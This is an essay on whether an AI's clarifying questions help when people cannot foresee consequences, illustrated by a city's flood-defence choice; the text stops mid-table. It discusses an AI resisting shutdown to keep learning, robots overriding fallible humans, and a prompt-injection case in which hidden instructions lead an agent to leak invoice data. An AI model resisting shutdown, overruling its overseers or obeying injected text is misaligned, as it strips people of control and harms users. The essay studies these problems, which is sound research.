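# Clarifying questions about consequences humans cannot foresee or evaluate

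## What a clarifying question assumes about the person who answers

A clarifying question is one that an AI asks a person before acting, to learn what the person wants. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, often treat such questions as a safeguard, because an unsure AI can ask instead of guessing. The safeguard works only if the person can answer. Many consequences of an AI's actions are too technical, remote or complex for the person to judge, and in those cases it is unclear what asking achieves.

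A clarifying question normally works because the person being asked already knows the answer and can easily state it. Suppose a manager tells an AI assistant, "Move Wednesday's meeting forward two days." Some English speakers take that to mean Monday and others Friday. The assistant might not find out which day the manager meant by studying the calendar, so it asks, and the manager says Monday.

Much of the research on clarifying questions is about ambiguity of this sort. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) sort ambiguous questions by what they leave out. "Who was the president?" lacks a year, and a question about when a television series starts may lack a country. They tested ten older-generation models. When told to look for ambiguity, most flagged well over half of the ambiguous questions, though many also flagged clear ones. When simply given the same questions to answer,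 the models nearly always answered without asking for clarification. The Claude models were the most likely to ask, but they did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

Newer agents do stop to ask questions, and Anthropic trains Claude to do so when a task is ambiguous. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's coding agent asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When the agent stopped on its own, it did so to clear up a vague request in 13% of cases and to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35%. These shares are rough because Claude sorted the cases. The choices between approaches matter more here because the user has to judge what each one would lead to, which is much harder than remembering what they meant.

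People who design these systems know that users cannot answer everything. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig studied questions about software bugs and contrasted "What URL appears in the error message?" with "What is the internal state of the cache manager?" The answer to the second question might be very useful, but the person who reported the bug does not have it. They trained a small model to ask relevant questions that users could answer, and it did as well as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions, though GPT-5 also played the user. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) includes a prompt that limits shopping agents to questions about what the shopper wants, because the shopper cannot answer anything else. In the experiment described in *Is That Clear?* (2026), every question offered two options and gave a benefit and a downside for each, so participants only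 had to say which they preferred.

This seems right for shopping and debugging. When debugging, an agent can inspect the cache itself. It is harder when the AI needs to know the person's wishes about something and the person cannot tell how those wishes apply to it.

### The same assumption in theory and in training

In an assistance game, an AI tries to satisfy a person's preferences, which it does not know at the start and learns from what the person says and does. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a two-player game with a shared reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the assistant, and θ represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. A separate term, T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), gives the probability that those actions turn state s into state s′.

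In the experiment, θ was a house in the building game Minecraft. The human could see the plan, and the assistant had to infer it by watching the human build, with more than 10^400 houses possible. When the assistant built a wall too high, the human broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the rest. The correction worked because anyone who has the plan can see immediately that a block is in the wrong place.

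Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, state that the human knows the goal and the robot must infer it. The human in their model also picks moves by their expected long-run value, which nobody can calculate without T, so this person must know both what they want and what their moves will bring about. Assistance games in general can include a person who is wrong about T. But the assistant would then need a good model of the person's mistakes as well as their wishes, and how useful an answer is would depend on that model.

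A more common way to train assistants is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs they rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues object that this discourages clarifying questions, because training rewards the single reply that raters like best, and that raters can be fooled into approving of unhelpful actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac add that a thumbs-up tends not to reflect an output's later consequences. Assistance games remove the incentive to fool the rater, since the reward depends on θ and not on anyone's rating. But they don't improve the person's forecast, and someone who is wrong about the consequences can mislead an assistant that is trying to help.

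### A city chooses its flood defences

Suppose a coastal city has an AI plan its flood defences. The AI has narrowed the options to two designs that cost the same and protect against the same storm. One is a concrete sea wall along the present shoreline, with a barrier beneath it that blocks groundwater. The other is an earth embankment half a kilometre inland, with no barrier beneath it, which leaves the low ground in front of it open to the sea. The AI is unsure which the city would prefer, so it asks the mayor.

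The first difference between the designs is technical and concerns groundwater chemistry. As seas rise, salt water moves into the fresh groundwater that coastal towns drink, and underground barriers can keep it out. But the groundwater rises too, and a sea wall may worsen flooding inland, according to *Hardening Shorelines to Reduce Saltwater Intrusion and Coastal Erosion*, an account from NOAA, the US government's ocean agency. Su, Befus and Hummel (2024), in *Shoreline barriers may amplify coastal groundwater hazards with sea-level rise*, needed simulations of water flow and salt transport to study how the shape of the barrier, the ground and the local hydrology affect the result, so the mayor can't be expected to work it out in her head.

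They differ also in where people will live sixty years from now. Flood defences can draw people towards the danger. In 1964 builders put up new levees at Char Jabbar, in what is now Bangladesh, and numerous people moved in behind them. In November 1970 a cyclone sent water over the top and about 6,000 people died, as *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* recounts. In the United States, 24% of all developed land lies within 250 metres of the edge of the official floodplain, and *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* projects that the clustering will last through 2060 if nobody acts. (That figure shows where the buildings are. It cannot show how many of them the line on the map attracted, since towns have always grown up near water.)

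The two effects also interact, so forecasting either the salt or the settlement requires forecasting the other. More households behind the wall would mean more wells, and pumping can pull salt inland. Rising groundwater might make some of the new streets too wet to build on and send builders elsewhere.

"Wall or embankment?" has the same form as "Monday or Friday?", and the mayor can answer it just as quickly.

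### What the mayor may be missing

Three different things can be wrong with her answer, and a remedy for one of them may be useless for another.

There may be a foresight gap, where the AI can foresee the result and the person cannot. The salt is probably an example. Say the AI's simulations predict that if the embankment is built, the eastern wells will be undrinkable in twenty years. The mayor certainly wants drinkable wells, but she picks the embankment because she likes the open beach and doesn't know it threatens the wells. An AI that treats her choice as evidence of her values will wrongly conclude that she puts the beach above the water supply, even though she answered honestly.

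The obvious fix is to tell her about the wells. That requires the AI to report what it expects, and her to have some way of checking the report. The AI may not report it, because a model may hold latent knowledge, meaning things it represents about the world but does not show in its outputs. For the checking, scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge unaided. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other alignment researchers, Leike gives the example of an AI that writes a whole code base. Human reviewers will miss bugs in it, but if a second AI points to a line and names an input that breaks it, a reviewer can check that claim fairly easily. Other methods split a judgement into parts small enough for a person to judge.

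Leike expects RLHF to start failing at about the point where people can no longer reliably evaluate the tasks, and hopes that machines will eventually do the intellectual work of evaluation and leave people to express their preferences. But Leike also concedes that it is very hard to express a preference when doing so requires understanding a complex situation, and doubts that anyone has a good way to tell which economic policies are good. Flood defence looks more like economic policy than like a software bug, because nobody can run a test today that makes the embankment fail.

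Or it may be that nobody can foresee the result. How many people live behind the wall in sixty years depends on interest rates, insurance law, and whether the next great storm comes in year five or year fifty. The AI can give odds that are better than a guess, because flood defences are well documented to attract settlement, but neither it nor the mayor can say which streets will fill up. Asking her to predict this would therefore give the AI no new information. She can still say how much risk she would accept on the city's behalf, but the AI would have to ask her that separately.

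Some proposals make humans responsible for the forecast from the start. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI that carries out orders of limited scope and can query its user before and during the work if it notices an ambiguity. In the discussion under the page, one participant explains that the AI does no very long-range forecasting and that "that part is up to the humans," but would have it describe the probable consequences of its plans so that people can check them. Those descriptions would help the mayor with the wells, but she would still have to supply the sixty-year forecast, which she does not have.

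The boundary between the two cases shifts as models improve, and the mayor may not be able to tell which one she is facing. If an AI tells her "nobody can know this", it might be right, or it might have a forecast that it has not shown her.

Finally, the person may have unsettled values, meaning that the AI can describe the result but the person has no settled view of its worth. Suppose the AI's forecast is perfect and everyone believes it. With the wall, 40,000 people will live on the low ground, safe in any ordinary year but exposed to a small chance of another Char Jabbar. With the embankment, that ground will be salt marsh, the eastern wells will be gone, and the city will be smaller. The mayor understands all this but does not know which outcome she prefers, so she has no existing preference for a clarifying question to elicit.

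Psychologists encountered this problem long ago in surveys that ask people to price things that have no market, such as an unspoiled landscape. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argue that such a survey creates the value by asking for it, so its designers should think of themselves as architects rather than archaeologists. *Knowing What You Want* (2011) also casts doubt on the belief that careful questioning reveals values people already hold. If they are right, whoever words the question influences the answer, and in the flood example that is the AI. *DiscoverLLM* (2026), a proposal for assistants that help users find out what they want, acknowledges that users who start with no direction may form their aims entirely through the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over them.

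There is some evidence that a little help is often enough for people to state a preference, at least about clothes. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy. Participants could state a preference straight away or first request examples or an explanation, and all of them made at least one request. They went on to state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. However, the study counted any preference that a participant wrote down. It does not show whether they would have written the same thing a week later or after a differently worded explanation, which would matter for a choice that binds a city for sixty years.

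Current agents are not very good at giving this help. In the same paper, a Claude model picked the right product 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences. When simulated shoppers first had to learn what they cared about, the model and shopper found the right product 27.6% of the time after five turns.

### Answers that hide the ambiguity

A mayor who is out of her depth may notice it, but Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes a failure that the person doesn't notice. (Arbital was an online reference work, and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of its material on AI alignment.) It starts from an old story, probably untrue, in which researchers train a neural network to find tanks hidden in a forest. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so the network learns to tell bright pictures from dim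 ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992 and traces the story to a question that Edward Fredkin probably raised at a conference in the 1960s, but the story works just as well as a thought experiment.

The photographs fit at least two concepts, tanks and sunshine, and Arbital calls this an ambiguous induction. A human who saw them might ask which one the researchers had in mind. Suppose instead that a machine asks questions in the standard machine-learning way, which assumes that the learner has roughly the right concept and needs only to find its exact boundary. Brightness is a simple concept, so the machine finds it first. It generates fields of random pixels at medium brightness and asks the user whether each one is a tank. The user sees grey fuzz and always says no, so the machine concludes that only very sunny pictures count as tanks.

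All of the user's answers were true. The user knows exactly what a tank is, doesn't have to predict anything, and has no doubts about values. But the user has no idea what the machine is trying to decide, so the answers increase the machine's confidence in the wrong concept.

The same could happen to the mayor. Suppose the city has approved twenty drainage schemes, all of which kept the streets dry and also happened to keep the wells fresh. The AI has learned that the city wants dry streets. To find out how dry, it shows her a series of sketches with slightly different water levels. She sorts them sensibly, but the AI never asks her about salt in the wells.

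Arbital suggests that a system should instead look for signs that more than one plausible idea fits its examples, and raise this with the user. For instance, it might block the concept it has already learned and see whether it can learn a different one from the same data. These are untested leads. One commenter doubts that the problem is about learning, because a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a human would say about the odd pictures and work out what was going on. In the commenter's view, the question is whether it is motivated to do so. The reply is that a system still learning what a "user" is, or what "wants" means, cannot yet rely on that ability. The commenter now looks right about tanks, since any current language model can tell a tank from a sunny day. But an AI that spots the ambiguity in the flood plan still has to explain it to the mayor in terms she can judge.

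Something close to the fable happened in 1992, when Lang and Baum tried to teach a network to read handwritten digits by having it question people. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) recount the attempt in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*. The algorithm kept showing people blurs halfway between a 5 and a 7, their answers were very inconsistent, and the attempt failed. Angluin and colleagues propose letting people say "I don't know". The learner may then give the blur any label, on the grounds that the label doesn't matter if a person can't tell. That is reasonable for a smudged digit, but the mayor may have no idea how much chloride to accept in the eastern wells, and the amount matters a great deal to the people who will drink from them.

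## How much an answer is worth when the person may be wrong

The mayor's answer can be useful even if she is sometimes wrong. Decision theorists measure how useful with the value of information, which is the expected gain from acting after hearing an answer, compared with acting without it:

VoI = E_y[ max_a E[U(a) | y] ] − max_a E[U(a)]

Here a is any action open to the AI, U(a) is how well that action turns out for the person, and y is the answer. The last term is the best result the AI can expect if it acts on what it already believes. The term before it is the best result the AI can expect after hearing an answer, averaged over all the answers it might hear. The AI should ask if the difference is larger than the loss caused by asking. An answer that would not change what the AI does is worth nothing by this measure, however much the AI learns from it.

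### A design nobody has built before

Suppose the AI now offers the city a third flood defence, of a kind nobody has built. The AI thinks the design has a 0.6 probability of being sound, in which case the city gains 10 (in some unit of money or welfare). Otherwise the defence ruins the wells and the city loses 20. The city can also decline the design and stay at 0.

If the AI had to decide alone, it would drop the design, because building it would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. A mayor who could always tell a sound design from a harmful one would approve only sound designs, gaining 10 in 60% of cases. That is worth 6 on average, which is the most an answer to this question can be worth.

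Now suppose her verdict is right with probability p. She approves a sound design with probability 0.6p and a harmful one with probability 0.4(1 − p), so following her verdict is worth 6p − 8(1 − p), or 14p − 8. This is 4.6 at p = 0.9 and zero at p ≈ 0.57. Building breaks even only if the design has a two-thirds chance of being sound, and below p ≈ 0.57 her approval isn't enough to raise the AI's estimate from 0.6 to two thirds. The AI would then do best to drop the design whatever she said, so her answer is worthless to it. Below about 0.43 her answer becomes valuable again because the AI could do the opposite of what she says, though few mayors would accept that. If the delay caused by asking lowers the city's payoff by 1, she has to be right about 64% of the time before the question is worthwhile.

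The AI also has to know p. If it believes p is 0.9 when p is really 0.55, it expects to gain 4.6 by following her but loses 0.3 on average, so the city would have done better if nobody had asked her. The loss is small with these numbers, but the AI has no reason to stop asking, because it expects each question to help.

A single accuracy figure can also mislead. Suppose the mayor approves every sound design but, because she can't see salt moving underground, rejects only one harmful design in five. She is right 68% of the time, well above the 57% threshold, yet following her is worth 6 − 0.8 × 8 = −0.4. How often she rejects harmful designs matters most here, and those are the designs whose consequences she cannot foresee.

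The threshold also rises with the AI's confidence. If the AI were 95% sure that the design was sound, building without asking would be worth 8.5 by its own estimate, and the mayor would have to be right more than 90% of the time to improve on that. If the AI distrusted her judgement, it would build without consulting her, whereas in the original example it would leave the wells alone.

A free question can still do harm, although a well-known theorem seems to rule this out. As Neth (2025) explains in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, that it is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and that learning changes neither its options nor its values. Neth doubts that AI agents will meet these conditions, partly because exact Bayesian updating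 is computationally intractable. In the mayor's case, an AI that is wrong about p can meet every condition and still lose by asking, because the theorem concerns only what the agent expects given its own beliefs.

### An assistant that calculates before it asks

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that makes language models do this calculation for users who make ambiguous requests. In the paper's question-answering experiments, it works as follows.

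1. A language model proposes five guesses at what the user means and weights each by how well it fits the conversation so far.
2. The model drafts five possible questions. For each one it imagines the reply of a user with each of the five intents, and updates its weights as if it had heard that reply.
3. It estimates how good its best response would be after each imagined reply, averages the results, and subtracts the cost to the user of reading the question and writing an answer.
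4. It asks the best question only if that value is higher than the value of acting at once.

This differs from asking questions until the uncertainty is gone. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a variant that values only reducing uncertainty, and with a small model it asked up to nine questions per conversation. REVOIR asked fewer than six and gave slightly better answers. When users could correct a bad answer afterwards, REVOIR asked less, because acting and being corrected was often less burdensome. That is sensible for a trivia question, but not for a decision that is hard to reverse, such as a city building a sea wall.

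The researchers also tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a simulated kitchen in which an agent cooks for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about six percentage points higher than an agent that always asked.

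These results are good for users who know what they want, but neither experiment tested a misinformed user, because the user in both was a program that the researchers had given the true intent. The closest test used an "inattentive" user who sometimes said "I don't remember exactly" or "Just go with your best guess". REVOIR performed well even when most replies were like this. But those replies only give the AI little information, while a confident wrong answer, such as the mayor's about the beach in the flood example, misleads it.

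The researchers ran a check with nine people that gives a hint of the problem. They told each person what the user had meant, showed them conversations, and asked whether the assistant's last answer would have satisfied them. In six cases, people accepted an answer that looked satisfactory but conflicted with the intent they had just read. These conversations were about trivia, and people will probably miss such conflicts in a groundwater plan too.

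### Deferring to a person who makes mistakes

So far the AI has used the answer as evidence. It could also hand over the decision, which is what most people imagine when they say that an AI should ask first. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this choice for a robot that wants to serve a human but is unsure what the human wants. The robot can act at once, which is worth U to the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait, and the human then either lets it proceed or switches it off. Its incentive to wait is

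Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that the human lets it proceed. The flood example is a small case of this game, with U equal to 10 or −20 and Δ equal to 14p − 8.

If the human is rational, and so stops the robot exactly when U is negative, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because she lets good plans proceed and stops bad ones. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U might be either positive or negative, even if it is almost sure of its plan. The result encouraged many researchers because it suggested that a machine would have an incentive to keep its off switch without being forced to.

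Human error weakens the incentive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is how steeply the human's willingness to approve a plan rises as the plan improves, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting therefore helps when the robot is unsure and her approval reliably reflects how good the plan is, but not when the robot is confident and she often overrules it for bad reasons. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not show the toddler an off switch. The mayor is somewhat like the toddler when she looks at a table of chloride readings, although she is competent at the rest of her job.

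The formula holds for many kinds of human error, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study only one in detail. They assume that the human makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. That is reasonable for someone choosing between two similar hotels. But higher stakes don't make the mayor more likely to notice the salt, because ruined wells are no easier to foresee than slightly brackish ones.

A small error rate can remove the incentive to ask. In an example that Neth adapts from Stuart Russell, who helped develop the off-switch game, an assistant called Rob must decide whether to book Alice a hotel. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any value between −10 and 90 to her. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice never errs. If her answers mislead Rob more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking.

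Neth points out that Rob would still want to hear what Alice says, but would not promise to obey her, because deferring means following her answer even when it is probably a mistake. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) similarly conclude in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that when a human sometimes gives bad orders, a robot that works out what the human wants and acts on that can do better than one that follows every order.

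That result depends on the robot having an accurate model of the human. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model omitted some of the things the human cared about disobeyed more than it should have, and in some cases it would have done better to obey blindly. An AI that has never considered the wells could treat the mayor's objection to a design as noise, since nothing in its model of her would explain it. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots richer models than they seem to need, because irrelevant extra features make a robot err towards obedience.

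All this work assumes that the human has the crucial knowledge. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption and let each side see part of the situation. They proved that if the AI already knows everything the human knows, it loses nothing by never deferring, even to a perfectly rational human. When the human knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer. The mayor's case falls between these extremes, because she and the AI each know things the other doesn't, she about the city and it about the aquifer.

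One of their examples shows how odd that middle ground is. A person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows which system its code was written for. Old-style code does little harm on the new system, but new-style code crashes the old one. If the AI always asks before running its code, the pair earn 1 on average. They do best, earning 1.75, if the AI runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code, because the person can then infer from being asked that the code is new-style. If the AI could tell the person which code it had, the person could make every decision correctly and the pair would earn 2. The mayor is limited instead by how much of the AI's knowledge she can take in.

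### Once the AI has learned all it can

The AI defers to the mayor because it is uncertain about what she wants, so the better it learns this from her, the less reason it has to defer. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into an objection to the whole approach.

It describes a hypothetical AI that thinks one of three utility functions is the true one and gives each a probability of one third. The AI comes to favour the first and starts pursuing it, and its programmers move towards the off switch. The AI takes this as evidence against the first function, which leaves the other two at 50% each. A compromise between them might satisfy neither. The humans, who know which function is right, might do better without the AI, so it seems the AI should let them switch it off.

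But the AI could instead avoid being switched off, study the humans until it knows which utility function is right, and then pursue that function itself. By its own estimate this is better than shutting down, so an AI that expects to learn more later has a reason to resist now. Making the AI believe that it can learn nothing by watching people doesn't help, because if what people do reveals nothing about the true utility function, the AI has no reason to defer to them either.

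This may be harmless if the AI ends up with the right utility function, but the danger is that it learns everything it can and is still wrong. That could happen if the AI assumes the mayor foresees the salt and so misreads her choice of the embankment, because further questions of the same kind would only make it more certain. By the time it ran out of useful questions, it would be confident and mistaken, and its own calculation would no longer give it a reason to wait for her approval.

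*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) relays Russell's defense of assistance games in an exchange with Yudkowsky. Russell argues that the AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the truth zero probability from the start. An AI with a broad enough starting belief, he says, would remain unsure, act cautiously and ask permission. If its goal were only slightly off, so that people got 99.9% of what they could have had, he thinks it would probably still serve them far better than their own efforts. He sees no problem with an AI that keeps observing instead of shutting down, as long as observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

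Yudkowsky replies that the AI can stop asking before it is certain. It stops when it expects the drawbacks of gathering more evidence to outweigh the benefits, and then acts on the average of its remaining beliefs. He expects that average to be far from human values under any learning rule anyone can currently write down. The blog concludes that the two men disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct.

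The flood example somewhat favours Yudkowsky on that point, because the AI doesn't need strange starting beliefs to make the mistake. It only has to misjudge what the mayor can foresee. Russell could answer that good starting beliefs would include the possibility that she doesn't know about the salt, and that the AI would work out what had happened if she later complained about the wells. That seems right, but it again requires a good model of the person's mistakes, which nobody has yet shown how to build. The embankment might also be finished by the time she complained.

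Recent work has made assistance games easier to solve without settling this dispute. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient methods that provably let a person and an assistant learn to work together over many rounds, even if the person's wishes change. The methods approach at least 63% of the best possible result, and a better guarantee would be computationally intractable. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac studied a toy block-building task with two possible goals and found that if the robot initially assigns the wrong goal a probability of more than two-thirds, it will build the wrong shape whatever the human does with the blocks. They solve this by having the robot treat each human move as a deliberate signal. Both papers assume the human knows the goal, so neither shows what happens when the human's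 signal rests on a false forecast.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to current AI systems. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result assumes an AI that already tries to maximise a human's utility, and nobody knows how to build one reliably. Neth adds that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. Such a model may ask or defer simply because its training rewarded doing so, whether or not the answer is worth anything.

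### What asking does besides inform the AI

An AI that follows this arithmetic will stop asking the mayor about groundwater once it learns how poor her forecasts are. But asking also gives her a veto, lets her know what the AI intends to do, delays the work, and makes her partly responsible for the result.

A veto can be worth having even at a low p, because it guards against the AI's own mistakes, which the AI cannot include in its calculation. The AI in the earlier example is 95% sure of the new design. If the true figure is 60%, the city loses 2 on average when the AI builds without asking. If the AI needs approval from a mayor who is right only 55% of the time, the average loss is 0.3. Her veto leaves the city 1.7 better off, although the AI would calculate that consulting her is a waste. If the AI's 95% is accurate, the same veto leaves the city about 3.7 worse off, because she will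 block many good designs. People should decide how much to give up for this protection, since an overconfident AI will always undervalue it.

For that reason, some researchers want deference to rest on something other than the AI's uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a way to modify any goal so that an AI pursuing it accepts changes. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of utility functions is enough to make an AI deferential in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes alignment researcher Paul Christiano's idea that training could make deference stable by rewarding it and penalising the AI for avoiding shutdown. If any of these works, the mayor will keep her veto even when the AI thinks little of her judgement, but she won't be any better at using it. If she refuses everything she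 doesn't understand, no new design will harm the wells, but the city will never get a good one either.

Asking also reveals the plan, and the value of this depends less on the mayor's own p. If the AI tells her that the embankment will probably ruin the eastern wells within twenty years, she can pass that on to a hydrologist or to the people who drink from the wells, one of whom may know enough to object. This benefit depends on how fully and fairly the AI describes the consequences. Asking only "Wall or embankment?" reveals almost nothing, and a slanted description can distort the answer.

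Delay is useful if somebody learns something in the meantime. Suppose the city spends a month drilling test wells, and the results identify a harmful design with 90% accuracy. By the earlier calculation, those results are worth 4.6, minus whatever the city loses by waiting, and this value does not depend on the mayor's p. If nobody investigates, the delay only leaves the city exposed to the next storm for another month.

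The mayor becomes responsible for the decision when she approves it, however little she understands. If the wells turn salty, the record will show that the AI asked and she said yes. This can help, because an official who must answer for a decision has a reason to get advice first. But if she has no adviser and no time to find one, her approval protects whoever built or deployed the AI without helping the people who rely on the eastern wells.

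## Separating what will happen from how much it matters

"Wall or embankment?" asks the mayor to forecast what each design will do and, in the same breath, to judge how good or bad that would be. She cannot forecast groundwater, but she knows the city and answers to the people who live in it. So the AI could do the forecasting itself and ask her only about the outcomes. Decision theory puts the two parts together like this:

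Value of a plan = Σ_o P(o | plan) × V(o)

Here o is an outcome, P(o | plan) is its probability if the city adopts the plan, and V(o) is its value. The AI supplies every P and the mayor supplies every V. To give V a definite meaning, the AI can set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 100. An outcome is then worth 60 if the mayor would be just as happy to get it for certain as to take a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst.

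Suppose the low ground by the sea is farmland today, and the AI boils its sixty-year forecast down to four outcomes. (The numbers are invented.)

| Plan | Outcome | P | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea wall | Houses replace the farms, the wells stay fresh, groundwater seeps into the old town's cellars | 0.9 | 80 |
| Sea wall | The same, and then a great storm comes over the wall | 0.1 | 0 |
| Embankment | The farms turn to salt marsh, the old town stays dry, the eastern wells turn salty | 0.8 | 60 |
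| Embankment | The farms turn to salt marsh, the old town stays dry, the wells stay fresh | 0.2 | 90 |

The wall scores 72 and the embankment 66, so the AI would recommend the wall. The mayor has only had to consider questions such as whether a drier old town would make up for the lost farmland, without saying anything about salt transport or housing markets. She can visit a few wet cellars and talk to the farmers to help her decide. The AI doesn't need exact numbers from her either. With these probabilities, the embankment scores higher only if she rates the outcome with salty wells above 67.5, so the AI can just ask whether she does.

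Separating what will happen from how much it matters also makes the mayor harder to misread. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a theorem by Leonard Savage showing that a rational person's choices between actions fit a sum like the one above, with the person's own beliefs as P and tastes as V. A single choice reveals only the total, which is how an AI could misread the mayor's choice of the embankment.

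Savage's result assumes that how much the mayor values an outcome doesn't depend on how the rest of the world turns out. Fresh wells would matter less to her if the city had built a desalination plant by then, so the AI would have to include the plant in its description of the outcome. Benavoli and colleagues drop this assumption and have their AI learn the value of each action as a whole. Their method is more general, but it doesn't separate what will happen from how much it matters, and that separation would help the mayor.

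In practice, forecasts and values are hard to separate. The mayor may care about the farmland because she expects the city to need the food, which is another forecast she could get wrong. The AI would do better to ask why she cares about the farmland, make the food forecast for her, and leave her to judge what she values for its own sake.

### How far ahead an AI can forecast

On questions that resolve soon, AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won the latest round by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters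 on ForecastBench* describes a similar result on a separate benchmark. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

The choice of AI forecaster matters. A team of all 274 bots finished about 12 points behind the professionals, and four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

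But these questions are short-range. Metaculus' *FutureEval* repeats its main tournament every four months, and a typical question in the spring was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The mayor needs to know about year twenty and year sixty. Tournament scores also only rank forecasters against each other, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, so a tie with the professionals is reassuring only on questions the professionals forecast well. The evidence on human forecasters also covers months. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study in which top forecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead.

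Developers can test a bot on past events by showing it only the information available at the time. To test a sixty-year forecast that way, they would need a model that had read nothing written since the 1960s.

A more capable model may forecast worse over longer horizons. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave about thirty language models the early part of a series of numbers and asked for a range of forecasts from low to high. Some series were artificial epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health measure reversed the growth. More capable models did worse on these (a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy), but better on series that grew in a straight line before a similar crash (+0.61). The stronger models had detected the exponential growth and raised the top of their range to follow it, so their high forecasts were far too high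 when the growth reversed.

House prices gave the same result. Given prices in 19 American cities up to December 2005, near the top of the housing bubble, the more capable models made worse forecasts for three years ahead (−0.67). Telling the models what the numbers measured fixed the problem for Covid-19 cases and reduced it for house prices, but made no difference for hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6's response mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise Brazilian prices, but its forecast still followed the trend, and its central estimate was about seven million times too high.

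Settlement behind a sea wall could well have this shape. Houses bring shops and schools, which bring more houses, until a storm or a nervous insurer stops the growth. The longest real series in the study looked only 48 months ahead, and a flood-planning AI would know much more than a column of figures, so the finding may not carry over. Still, the mayor's decision is sensitive to errors of this kind. If the chance of a storm coming over the wall is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the wall's score drops to 64 and the embankment wins. The AI should therefore give her a range and tell her where the recommendation flips, which here is at 0.175. (Whether it reports its forecast honestly is a separate problem.)

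### What the description has to include

The mayor can value only what the AI describes to her. If the AI leaves out the wells, she will rate the embankment 90 whichever way the salt moves, and it will score well above the wall even if the AI's probabilities are accurate. But the AI can't describe everything, because she would stop reading.

A small-scale version of this problem arises with AI agents that ask permission before they act. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An attacker has hidden instructions in a supplier's note, and these lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so a user who sees only the request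 has no reason to refuse.

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four screens. The two fullest screens contained the same facts, but one listed them in time order, while the other linked them and stated their combined consequence, for example that an attachment came from raw invoice rows.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
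|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
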